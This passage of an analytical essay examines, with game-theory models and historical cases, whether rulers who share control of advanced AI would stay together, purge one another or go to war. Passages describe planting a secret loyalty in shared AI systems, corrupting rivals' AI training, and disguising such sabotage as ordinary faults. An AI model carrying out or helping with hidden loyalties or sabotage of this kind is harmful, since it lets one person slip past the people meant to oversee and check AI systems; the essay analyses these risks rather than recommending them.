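Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a democratic version, in which people who lose their place in government keep their votes. Rulers 3 and 4 would then exclude ruler 5 and govern as a pair. Ruler 3 would be safe, because ruler 5 could still vote against any attempt by ruler 4 to govern alone. Five people who each held a key to one AI system could copy this arrangement with keys that nobody could revoke. A majority might shut two members out of everyday decisions, but those two could still help block a further seizure of power.

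In the model, every ruler is assumed to always want a larger share. But a ruler who could be satisfied with a limited share might gain nothing from ousting a colleague, and would suffer from the upheaval. Such a ruler would have reason to attack only out of fear. A group made up mostly of such rulers could therefore be more stable than these calculations suggest, provided its members knew what the others wanted.

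### Why a ruler might choose to be weaker

Strength can make a ruler a target. Suppose a fourth ruler with a power of 7.5 joins the group of rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The original three have a combined power of 12 and know they would be stable without the newcomer, so they remove the newcomer at once.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by saying that no winning group that includes the strongest ruler would be stable. By their rule, two such groups would be stable, {3, 5, 7.5} and {4, 5, 7.5}. The outcome doesn't change, because rulers 3, 4 and 5 each get a larger share without the strongest ruler.

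Soviet leaders did something similar after Stalin died in March 1953. Lavrentiy Beria controlled the security police, and his colleagues had good reason to fear him. They arrested him in June and had him shot in December. Several of them continued to share power.

More weapons would not necessarily have saved the strongest ruler in the example. Even with a power of 11.5, this ruler would lose to the other three. But if the ruler gave up weapons until their power fell to 4.5, rulers 3 and 4 would keep them and remove ruler 5, because a group of 3, 4 and 4.5 has less total power than a group of 3, 4 and 5. Ruler 5 could respond by disarming, so the two might compete to be weaker.

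Acemoglu and colleagues stress that weakness isn't always an advantage. With any power above 12, the fourth ruler could have defeated all the others and ruled alone.

Disarmament also works only if it is genuine. Suppose the fourth ruler appeared to have a power of 4.5 but secretly kept 7.5. The rulers with powers of 3 and 4 would help remove the ruler with a power of 5. Their combined power would be only 7, so the fourth ruler could then reveal the hidden weapons and remove them both.

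### Gaining power without colleagues noticing

Hidden power is central to another theory of how shared rule ends, presented in Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. In this theory, a dictator can use the advantages of office to gain power at the expense of allies, who can deter this only by threatening a coup. Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the allies can still carry out that threat, and a dictator *established* after becoming too strong for the threat to be credible.

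The threat is weak because a coup is dangerous and the allies cannot be sure what the dictator is doing. Suppose that a dictator makes a serious attempt to gain power in one year out of five. The allies notice something suspicious in 80% of those years, but also in 30% of the other years, since a dictator may have innocent reasons to replace a general. When they see a warning sign, there is only a 40% chance that the dictator is making an attempt. If they would lose 50 units of whatever they value by letting an attempt succeed, and 25 by revolting, they should revolt only when they are more than 50% sure. They therefore do nothing, even though 80% of the dictator's attempts come with a warning.

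Each gain in power can make the dictator's next one easier. If the dictator's new strength raised the allies' losses from a revolt from 25 to 45, they would have to be more than 90% sure before acting. A series of small gains, none large enough to justify a coup, can turn a contested dictatorship into an established one.

This process could also break up the stable group of three. Suppose ruler 5 secretly gains half a unit of power each year. After four years, ruler 5 is as strong as the other two combined, and soon afterwards can remove them. Rulers 3 and 4 could prevent this by acting together before then, but ruler 3 would then be alone with ruler 4, who would remove ruler 3 next. Ruler 3 would do best to wait until the last moment, which is hard to identify when the growth is secret. The fear that keeps three rulers together can therefore delay resistance to one who is becoming too strong.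 In a larger group, each member may also hope that someone else will take the risk.

Regular meetings and shared institutions can reduce the secrecy. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that councils and parties help a dictator's allies monitor the dictator, but protect the allies only when they could credibly rebel. Committee members who had no forces and no keys could watch a colleague take over but be unable to stop it.

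### How often dictators escape their colleagues

A failed coup can free a leader from the colleagues who were supposed to restrain him. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, examines 139 failed coups in a sample of dictatorships from 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. It measures leaders' personal control each year using a score from 0 to 1 developed by Geddes and colleagues. The score rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt, but by 0.06 in a year when the leader survived one. The paper's statistical model predicts a rise from about 0.37 to 0.50 within two years of a failed coup.

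Leaders who face coups may differ from other leaders, so Timoneda and colleagues also compared 23 leaders who had survived one with a weighted mix of otherwise similar leaders who had not. The two groups' scores followed similar paths before the coup attempts. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher than the comparison group's. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil war had no comparable effect, which suggests that a threat from inside the regime matters more than general danger.

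Leaders tightened their hold mainly on the army and security services, and this effect remained when the researchers left officer purges out of the score. The overall effect was weaker over longer periods, and often too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Timoneda and colleagues explain that after a failed coup, the leader learns who is disloyal, and his opponents are temporarily unable to try again. Members of the ruling group who stayed out of the plot also see that another faction might have removed them along with him. They may accept his new powers to keep their own positions.

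In Libya, rule by a council shrank to rule by one man. Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 as chairman of a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he seemed to be losing influence. Some council members joined a failed coup against him in 1975. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and gave sensitive military posts to men from his tribe and later his family. He abolished the council in 1977 and ruled until 2011.

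In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène had already begun taking power from his colleagues when a failed coup sped up the process. He headed a council of 26 members after he seized power in 1965. In 1967 he stopped calling meetings of the council, where his opponents had a majority, and made decisions in the cabinet, which he controlled. He then removed or reassigned five council members. Within days, the head of the army, Tahar Zbiri, attempted a coup. It failed, and Boumédiène took personal command of the armed forces. The council had 14 members by 1970 and eight when he fell fatally ill in 1978.

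A coup is the main way a leader's colleagues can act against him. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, so an attempt is about as likely to strengthen him as to remove him.

Most dictators try to gain at least some personal control. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* covers 466 leaders, of whom 373 (80%) took at least one of the eight steps that make up its score for personal control. The most common first step was to appoint loyal people, usually within the leader's first year. Of the 93 who took none, Leonid Brezhnev lasted 18 years and Burkina Faso's Sangoulé Lamizana lasted 14, but the other 91 averaged only 2.7 years in office. Perhaps leaders who don't protect themselves soon fall, but some of the 91 may have lost power before they had time to take any of the steps.

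These figures support a weaker claim than Tullock's. Leaders usually try to gain power over their colleagues, but many don't get very far. A leader can appoint a loyal general without controlling everything, and the average score was only about 0.37. Of 287 leaders who began to take control of the military in one of the six most common ways, 196 never took a second, separate step. Neither study counts how many juntas became one-man regimes, and the figures don't show that most dictators end up ruling alone.

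Juntas also often end before they can shrink to one ruler. *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* reports that collegial military regimes are fragile mainly because they are more likely to give way to democracy, not because they more often become other kinds of autocracy. Geddes and colleagues explain that officers value the army's unity and may return to their barracks when political quarrels threaten to divide it. Officers also remove their leaders more often than elites in other autocracies do, so a junta member who tries to dominate the others runs a real risk of being removed.

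### What AI would change

Many juntas avoided becoming one-man regimes by giving up power. Their officers could often keep their careers and rely on the army to protect them, but a ruler who gave up control of AI might have no leverage left. That would remove this way of avoiding one-man rule.

The balance of power could also change much faster than in the past. Suppose that three rulers begin with equal forces, and that one ruler's forces double every six months while the others' double every eight. After two years, the first ruler is as strong as the other two combined. With five rulers, the first would take four years to match the other four. Past rulers could outgrow their colleagues, but recruiting and training loyal soldiers took time, and others could see it happening. Colleagues who expected to fall behind might attack early, which could start a war.

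Under joint control, no ruler would have separate forces that could outgrow the others', but one could still plant a secret loyalty in the shared AI systems. This would be the most extreme form of the hidden power that Svolik describes, because the official balance could stay unchanged until that ruler gave an order. Five rulers with one key each might look equal when one of them already controlled everything. Human conspirators have to recruit people who might talk, but a ruler who planted a secret loyalty with the help of AI might not have to tell anyone.

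Suspicion of such loyalties alone could weaken the group. A ruler who wasn't sure their own AI forces would obey could not credibly threaten to use them. A leader might also use a rumour of sabotage as effectively as past leaders have used failed coups, to persuade the others to accept emergency control over all AI training.

Better surveillance could protect shared rule or destroy it, depending on who had access. If all the rulers could inspect one another's forces and AI systems, they would raise fewer false alarms. In the earlier example, reducing false alarms from 30% of ordinary years to 5% would raise the allies' confidence in a warning from 40% to 80%. A revolt would then be worthwhile, and a leader who expected one might not try to gain power. Inspections would also let rulers prove that they had disarmed.

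If only one of the rulers had access to the surveillance, that ruler would learn everything leaders now learn from a failed coup, without having to face one. That ruler would know who was disloyal, who was wavering and which colleagues were talking to each other, so the others would never have the chance to organise.

AI would make it easier to remove a colleague. In the past, a purged general's troops might mutiny, and a purged minister might take knowledge and followers that the regime needed. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that rulers lose very little by changing the ruling group. That assumption may fit rulers with obedient AI better than it fits most juntas. A powerful ruler would also have less need for weaker colleagues' help in governing.

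If machines replaced everyone in the security forces, fewer people would be able to attempt a coup. Timoneda and colleagues note that serving members of these forces took part in more than 96% of coup attempts since 1946. Without them, only the rulers could plot against one another, so a leader would have fewer failed coups to exploit. But fellow rulers who had relied on friends in the army to protect them would have to find another source of leverage.

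Rulers might also live much longer, because AI could speed up medical research or let rulers copy their minds. Under the model, longer lives make betrayal less attractive. Suppose that ruler 3 joins ruler 4 in removing ruler 5, but ruler 4 needs several years to prepare the next attack. If ruler 3 has a 10% chance of dying each year, the betrayal is worthwhile if the pair lasts more than about eight years. If that chance is 1%, the pair would have to last about 87 years. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would almost never gain from a temporary advantage that ended in their own removal.

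Longer lives would prevent another kind of collapse, in which the death of one ruler can turn a stable group of three into an unstable pair. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared power in Rome until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC. Four years later, Caesar and Pompey were at war.

But a long life also gives a patient leader more time to gain control. At the average rate in years without a coup attempt, a dictator's score would take about 70 years to rise from 0.37 to 1. This estimate is rough, because scores rose more slowly after about 20 years. The average dictator in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data lasted less than nine years, and death has probably stopped many leaders who would otherwise have kept gaining power.

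Some of these changes could make shared rule more stable. Three or more patient rulers who could inspect one another's forces might be more secure than any past junta. The danger would be greatest if one ruler secretly controlled AI training and was the only one able to use surveillance, because neither fear of the next betrayal nor the threat of revolt would then restrain that ruler.

### How long shared rule would have to last

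Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up to a large risk over a long enough period. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance that shared rule survives for *t* years is (1 − yearly risk)^t.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

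If shared rule had a 1% chance each year of shrinking to one ruler, it would probably outlast most past dictatorships but would have only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Settling distant galaxies would take millions of years or more. If rulers had to keep cooperating throughout that time, even a yearly risk of one in 10,000 would be far too high for shared rule to last.

The collapse of shared rule into one-man rule mattered less in the past because it was usually temporary. For example, Mao's colleagues began to share power again after he died. Suppose that shared rule has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and that one-man rule has a 5% chance of giving way to shared rule. In the long run, shared rule would prevail about 83% of the time. If a lone ruler never died and nobody could remove them, the 5% chance would fall to zero and the first collapse would be permanent.

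The yearly risk might not stay constant, though. The early years could be the most dangerous, while AI systems were improving quickly and nobody had settled who controlled what. If the risk began at 1% and became 5% smaller each year, shared rule would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever. Nobody knows how quickly the risk would fall. Lasting stability would require it to keep falling towards zero, not just become small.

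Rulers could avoid this problem by dividing resources early, in a way that nobody could reverse. They would then have to cooperate only until the division was complete. In the case above, five independent rulers score 48.4% and one scores 25%. With a 1% yearly risk of a collapse that leaves one of the five in charge at random, the expected score is about 46% if they divide the galaxies after ten years, 34% after a century, and barely more than 25% after a thousand years.

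To last, a division among the rulers would have to put each share physically out of the others' reach or rely on AI systems that no one could redirect. Whoever later gained control of all the AI systems could ignore a signed agreement. Spacecraft that had already left for different galaxies at close to the speed of light would be very hard to catch, but they would still have to carry out their owners' wishes when they arrived.

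Dividing early would also give the rulers less time to reflect, learn from one another and find trades that benefit them all. Ten years might be enough to divide the galaxies but not to decide what to do with them. The rulers could fix only the shares at first and let each owner decide later how to use their share, but each owner would then rule that share alone, and nobody else could veto an atrocity there. Any limits on cruelty would have to be part of the original division, because the others might never have another chance to impose them.

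## Whether rival rulers would fight

Two rulers who each command their own AI forces could fight over the galaxies, but a war would destroy some of what they both wanted. Both would do better to agree, without fighting, on roughly the division they expected a war to produce. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why leaders who understand this ever fail to reach such a deal. This question matters mainly when rulers control separate forces, because struggles between rulers who share control would look more like the purges described above.

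### Deals that both rulers would prefer to war

Suppose rulers A and B want the same 100 galaxies. A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and the winner would take them all. By fighting, each ruler would lose the equivalent of 15 galaxies, counting both the damage and the personal danger. On average, war would then be worth 55 galaxies to A (70 − 15) and 15 to B (30 − 15). Both would prefer any peaceful deal that gave A between 55 and 85 galaxies and B the rest.

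In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the two rulers' costs as shares of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is between

p − a and p + b

The range of deals both rulers would accept is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so the less they would lose, the fewer acceptable deals there are. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Rulers with robot armies could shift even more of the losses away from themselves. If each ruler's loss from fighting fell from 15 galaxies to one, both would accept only deals that gave A between 69 and 71.

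Fearon also assumed that leaders don't enjoy gambling with what they have. This holds for rulers with linear values, and rulers with satiable values are even less willing to gamble. If one galaxy would satisfy B completely, B would rather accept one than fight for a 30% chance of a hundred. War is therefore most likely between two rulers who always want more.

### Secret strengths and bluffs

Two rulers may find no acceptable deal if both are too optimistic about winning. If A and B each believed they had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 55 of the 100 galaxies, so no split would satisfy both. No deal is acceptable to both when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% by a margin larger than their combined losses from fighting.

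Rival rulers could compare what they know, but each might gain by hiding or exaggerating it. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them this, and explaining its plans in full would have helped them prepare.

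A ruler may also accept a high risk of war in the hope of a better deal. Suppose that A and B are equally strong and are dividing 100 galaxies. In a war, A would lose the equivalent of ten galaxies, and B would lose the equivalent of either five or 25, with equal probability, but only B knows which. If A demands 55 galaxies, B will always agree. If A demands 75, B will agree only if it would lose 25 in a war. The larger demand starts a war half the time, yet it brings A 57.5 galaxies on average. If B would lose only five, it could say so, but A would have no reason to believe it, because B would also gain by saying so if it would lose 25.

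AI could make these misjudgements more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Using a secret cyberweapon to prove its power would also show the victim which flaw to repair.

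In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mostly from a long period of uncertainty before AI reaches human level. After that, AI might help rulers agree about their chances in a war. Fearon notes that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Two superintelligent advisers might come close to such agreement, and better lie detection could expose bluffs. But a ruler who learned exactly how far ahead a rival was might decide to attack sooner.

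### When power is about to shift

Rulers who know everything about each other may still fight if they cannot trust each other's promises. Suppose that A is weak now but will soon be strong. A could promise to remain generous, but later nothing would force A to keep that promise. B may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. As Fearon explains, B fears the peace terms that A will be able to impose, even if B does not expect A to attack. German leaders had a similar worry about Russia's growing strength in 1914, and Russia could not guarantee that it would show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger.

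Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power explain several apparently different kinds of war. Suppose that war destroys a share *d* of everything, and that A's chance of winning is about to rise by an amount Δ. If B cares enough about the future, B will prefer war to any peace that A can credibly offer when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what B would lose by waiting until A was stronger, and the right side is what war would destroy.

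Surprise attacks follow the same rule. Fearon compares the rulers to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell points out that a gunslinger who keeps talking gives the other a chance to shoot first, which is a shift in power. In this case, Δ in his formula is the difference between a ruler's chance of winning after striking first and after being struck first.

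| Share that war would destroy | Shift in odds, or first-strike advantage, above which peace fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| A third | 50 points |
| Half | 100 points |

In this model, nobody would start a war that destroyed more than half of everything, because the odds cannot shift by more than 100 percentage points.

With advanced AI, the danger could be greater than the table suggests. Powell assumes that war would be equally destructive before and after the shift, so even a ruler who was certain to win would leave the other a share of resources to avoid a fight. But a ruler with far better AI might be able to disarm the other with hardly any damage. Suppose rulers A and B are equally strong today, but A will soon be certain to win a war that destroys only 1% of resources. B can expect to keep only about 1% once A is stronger. B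 would do better to attack now even if the war destroyed 97% of resources, because a 50% chance of winning the remaining 3% is worth 1.5%.

The size of the universe makes this worse. A war on Earth could kill billions of people and still leave almost all of the 20 billion reachable galaxies available, as long as someone survived to settle them. For a ruler who always wanted more galaxies and did not care about those people, *d* would be close to zero, and even a slight shift in power could justify an attack. Fear of dying might restrain such a ruler more than the destruction would.

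Whether a shift in power counts as rapid depends on how patient the rulers are. Suppose that A's chance of winning a war rises steadily from 50% to 100%, and that war would destroy 10% of resources. A can compensate B by letting B use nearly all the resources during the shift. If B values each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's, this can keep the peace as long as the shift takes more than about ten years. If B values them only 0.1% less, the shift would have to take almost 500 years. Patience makes B more willing to attack because B cares more about the long period after the shift. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, patience helped to keep three rulers together. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years might treat a century-long shift as sudden.

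AI could easily cause shifts of this size. The LessWrong essay estimates that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all others, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier promises.

A rising ruler could reduce the danger of war by giving some of the new strength to rivals. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A ruler with a better AI system could share copies of it or the chips to run it, though the others would have to trust that the copies were not secretly designed to serve that ruler.

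Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because Finnish leaders expected him to use his improved position to demand more. Factories that make advanced chips could matter in the same way in a dispute between rulers, and Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of these chips comes from Taiwan. Powell calculates that a single concession can cause a war only if it shifts the odds by more than the amounts in the table. Rulers might therefore be able to hand over assets safely in small steps.

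Powell also explains how war can occur without any shift in power, since deterring an enemy forever may take more resources than fighting once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose that two equally strong rulers each hold half of all resources and must spend a fifth of their share on weapons forever, while a war would destroy a tenth of everything and leave the winner with the rest and no need for weapons. In peace, each ruler keeps 40% of all resources after paying for weapons. In war, each has an even chance of winning 90%, which is worth 45% on average.

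AI would remove at least one motive for war. In another of Powell's models, leaders fight because victory helps them keep power at home. A ruler with obedient AI forces and no domestic opponents would not need a victory for that purpose.

### Prizes that rulers cannot divide

Some prizes are difficult to share. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon thinks such prizes rarely explain wars by themselves, because leaders can usually draw lots or offer compensation, as Ord also suggests. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

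Powell argues that an indivisible prize is another commitment problem. If one side has a 70% chance of winning a war, a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of the prize offers both sides the same odds without the destruction. But the loser may refuse to accept the result. AI systems that both rulers trusted could run the lottery and hand over the prize. With billions of galaxies available, the ruler who got the prize could also easily compensate the other, unless the prize was sole control of an AI system that could seize everything else.

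### Whether the first to strike would win

Seth Herd expects that rival rulers with self-improving AI would strike first, which is partly why Herd prefers one ruler to several. A ruler could build hidden factories underground or far from Earth, develop new weapons and attack before anyone could respond. The loser might never be able to retaliate, so rulers could not learn to cooperate through repeated dealings. Herd accepts that a handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, as nine nuclear powers have done so far, but doubts that this could last, because each new invention might give someone a way to win.

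*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument mathematically. With nuclear weapons, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify a strike when π is 10%, but only about 12 when π is 90%. The paper treats retaliation as impossible in a race to human-level AI because it assumes the winner would completely dominate everyone else.

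In his essay for Perry World House, Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another even with human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. But even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

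Herd's argument also has a gap. If striking first were easy and decisive, the first ruler with advanced AI could have stopped anyone else from getting it, so there would never have been several rulers. If it were difficult, rulers would have less reason to try. Herd's scenario is most plausible if several rulers obtain similar AI at about the same time and only later discover a decisive weapon.

AI could favour attackers in several ways, and not all of them make war more likely. According to Fearon, the danger comes from weapons that make a ruler more likely to win if they strike first. Weapons that only reduce an attacker's losses leave fewer deals that both sides would accept, but don't eliminate them. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely may discourage war, because leaders fear losing everything.

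Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure. But a plague would mainly be useful for killing people or threatening to, and would not disarm a ruler whose army consisted of machines. A cyberattack that disabled the machines could win a war. These are informed guesses about weapons that mostly don't exist yet.

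### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter a bid for dominance before it produces a decisive weapon. If one state came close to building superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, fearing either that it would succeed or that its makers would lose control of the AI. A state that expected sabotage would not make the bid. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

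The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its data or degrade its training. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computers that ran the project's cooling and power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not easily protect itself. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still reach it.

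They don't expect this balance to maintain itself, so they want states to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their AI projects. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to limit missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

In Powell's terms, MAIM would prevent a war by preventing the shift in power that might cause it. But it would do this by stopping everyone from building superintelligence, which would postpone rule by a few as well as rule by one. If several rulers already had superintelligence, each would need a way to disable the others' systems. That could be much harder once those systems had designed their own defences or spread into space.

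*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence of this kind could be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that projects might become resistant to spies and hackers. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

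Secrecy creates another problem, because a state that mistook sabotage for an ordinary training fault would not be deterred from trying again. A state might also retaliate against an innocent rival after mistaking a fault for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in how often training goes wrong anyway, because this would help to disguise sabotage.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, especially while leaders dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The researchers think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. By then, there might be little time to warn the rival or negotiate.

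Some later work focuses on reassuring rivals instead of threatening them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to dominate other countries, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Rendall and colleagues also recommend avoiding a race, and think China does not yet seem determined to be first to superintelligence. However, President Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins in AI wins overall.

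### Threats and the race to commit first

Rulers could also destroy value without a war, by carrying out threats like Alice's threat against animals in Forethought's example. Suppose that a share *s* of all resources goes to carrying out such threats, that everything else is used perfectly, and that each unit spent on a threat does *h* times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The future then scores

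(1 − s) − hs

If *s* is 1% and *h* is 10, the score is 89%. If *h* is 100 instead, the score falls to −1%, so even a few threats could make the whole future worse than nothing.

Forethought finds that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to this danger, and recommends preventing such threats even if that requires sacrifices. A law against them might help, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last. Rulers who expected to gain from threats would have reason to oppose it. Forethought hasn't studied the problem in depth, and others have published little about it, partly because describing threats might encourage people to make them.

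Carrying out a threat after a rival has refused to give in usually brings a ruler no benefit. To be believed, the ruler may therefore have to commit in advance, for instance by ordering an AI system to carry out the threat automatically if the rival refuses. But the rival could commit first, and just as firmly, to never giving in, and if the ruler knew this, the threat would be pointless. So each has a reason to commit before the other does.

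The same race can happen in ordinary bargaining. Suppose two rulers, A and B, are dividing 100 galaxies. Each can stay flexible or commit to fighting unless they get 80. The table shows what each would get.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50 and 50 | 20 and 80 |
| A commits to 80 | 80 and 20 | War, worth 10 to each |

If A commits first and B sees it, B's best option is to accept 20 galaxies. But if neither can see what the other has done, both may commit and end up at war. If both use the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it alone, each commits 75% of the time. They fight about 56% of the time and get an average of 27.5 galaxies each, compared with 50 if both had stayed flexible.

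Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would help them both to cooperate and to coerce others. It could also speed up the race to commit, because a ruler might commit within seconds, before learning what others wanted or had already done. Rulers could avoid this if they inspected one another's AI systems before anyone was able to commit. They could also make conditional commitments to accept an even split and fight only those who demanded more. Two rulers who did this with 100 galaxies to divide would get 50 each, provided they agreed on what counted as even. One might think it meant equal numbers of galaxies, while the other thought it meant equal satisfaction.

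### Races to claim space

If the rulers didn't agree on how to divide the galaxies, they might race to reach them first. Economists often study such contests with a model devised by Tullock, the author of *Autocracy*. Each of N equal rulers chooses how much to spend, and gets a share of the prize in proportion to their share of total spending. When each has chosen the best response to the others, the proportion of the prize's value that they spend in total is

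(N − 1) / N

Two rulers racing for a prize use up half its value, five use up 80% and ten use up 90%. A lone ruler has nobody to race, so wastes none of it.

However, rulers can use only what they already have. If they began with just the Milky Way, they could burn all of it for fuel and lose only one of 20 billion galaxies. They would waste much more if they then burned most of each new galaxy to reach the next one sooner. Haste could also do lasting harm, since a ruler might send out spacecraft with instructions that nobody had thought through and nobody could later change.

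A race could also lead to war before anyone launched. If the first ruler to launch would gain a permanent lead, the others might attack to prevent the kind of sudden shift in power that Powell describes. Assigning each ruler a different part of the sky would remove the reason to hurry, but only if the rulers trusted one another to stay within their own parts.

### How much risk of war shared rule can bear

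A war between rulers could destroy everything, or it could do little damage and leave one winner. These outcomes affect the comparison with autocracy very differently. Suppose that a peaceful oligarchy is worth *k* times as much as an autocracy, and that a conflict with probability *c* would destroy a share *L* of the oligarchy's value. Oligarchy is then better only if

k(1 − cL) > 1

If war would destroy everything, *L* is 1, and the risk of war must be below 1 − 1/*k* for an oligarchy to be better than an autocracy. That limit is 9% if a peaceful oligarchy is worth 1.1 times as much as an autocracy, 33% if it is worth 1.5 times as much, and 90% if it is worth ten times as much.

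A war that left one winner and did no other damage would turn the oligarchy into an autocracy. If the winner were no worse than a typical lone ruler, oligarchy would still be better on average unless such a war were certain. If the war destroyed a share *D* of all resources before the winner took the rest, oligarchy would be better only if the risk of war were below (k − 1) / (k − 1 + D). The table shows the highest risk of war at which oligarchy is no worse than autocracy.

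| Value of peaceful oligarchy relative to autocracy (k) | War destroys everything | War destroys half and leaves one winner | War destroys a tenth and leaves one winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A winner who was crueller than a typical lone ruler would lower these limits. A conflict that caused great suffering would also lower them, because *L* could then be greater than 1. If *L* were 2, the limits in the second column would halve, to 17% when *k* is 1.5 and 45% when *k* is 10.

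*k* depends on who the rulers are. If a quarter of candidates are bodhisattvas and a quarter are rivals, five independent rulers are worth about 1.9 times as much as one, so five are better than one as long as the added risk of total destruction is below 48%. But if there is an 80% chance that all five share the same values, they are worth only about 1.2 times as much, and the limit falls to 16%. If nearly any ruler would come to good values, so that one ruler scored 90% and several scored 95%, the limit would be about 5%.

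These limits apply to the total risk over the whole time that rulers could fight each other, so the yearly risk must be much lower. A total risk of 33% corresponds to about 0.4% a year over a century, or 0.04% a year over a thousand years.

The formula also assumes that autocracy carries no risk of war. That may be true once one ruler is secure, but becoming secure could require defeating everyone else. If several rulers already hold power, trying to prevent war by replacing them with a single ruler could start a war.

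## Agreements among rulers that AI could enforce

Rulers who could make unbreakable promises would have less reason to attack a rival who was growing stronger, or to fear that their colleagues would vote them out. Courts and police enforce ordinary contracts, but rulers would have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. AI systems might do this instead. In an *AI-enforced agreement*, AI systems monitor the terms and carry them out, and no single party can redirect the systems.

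AI enforcement would hold rulers to agreements they had signed, but they could still refuse to sign. Forethought expects superintelligence to make commitments more credible, but still finds it surprisingly hard to stop people from free-riding on others' contributions to shared goods.

### What makes a bargain enforceable

Suppose two rulers agree not to build secret weapons. They must define "weapon" the same way, or each will accuse the other of cheating. Each also needs proof that the other is complying. The penalty for cheating must be one that the cheater cannot cancel, because a ruler who already had a decisive weapon would ignore a fine.

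How good the proof must be depends on what a cheat could win. Let *s* be a ruler's share of all resources and *c* the chance that inspectors detect cheating. Suppose that an undetected cheat takes everything and a detected one loses everything. Cheating is then worth 1 − c on average and honesty is worth *s*, so a ruler who always wants more will stay honest only if

c > 1 − s

To deter cheating, two equal rulers need a detection rate above 50%, five need one above 80%, and 25 need one above 96%, because each ruler in a larger group has less to lose. Milder penalties also raise the required rate. If a ruler caught cheating lost only a tenth of their share, even two equal rulers would need a detection rate above 91%. A ruler who was satisfied with their share would have little reason to cheat, even if the detection rate were low.

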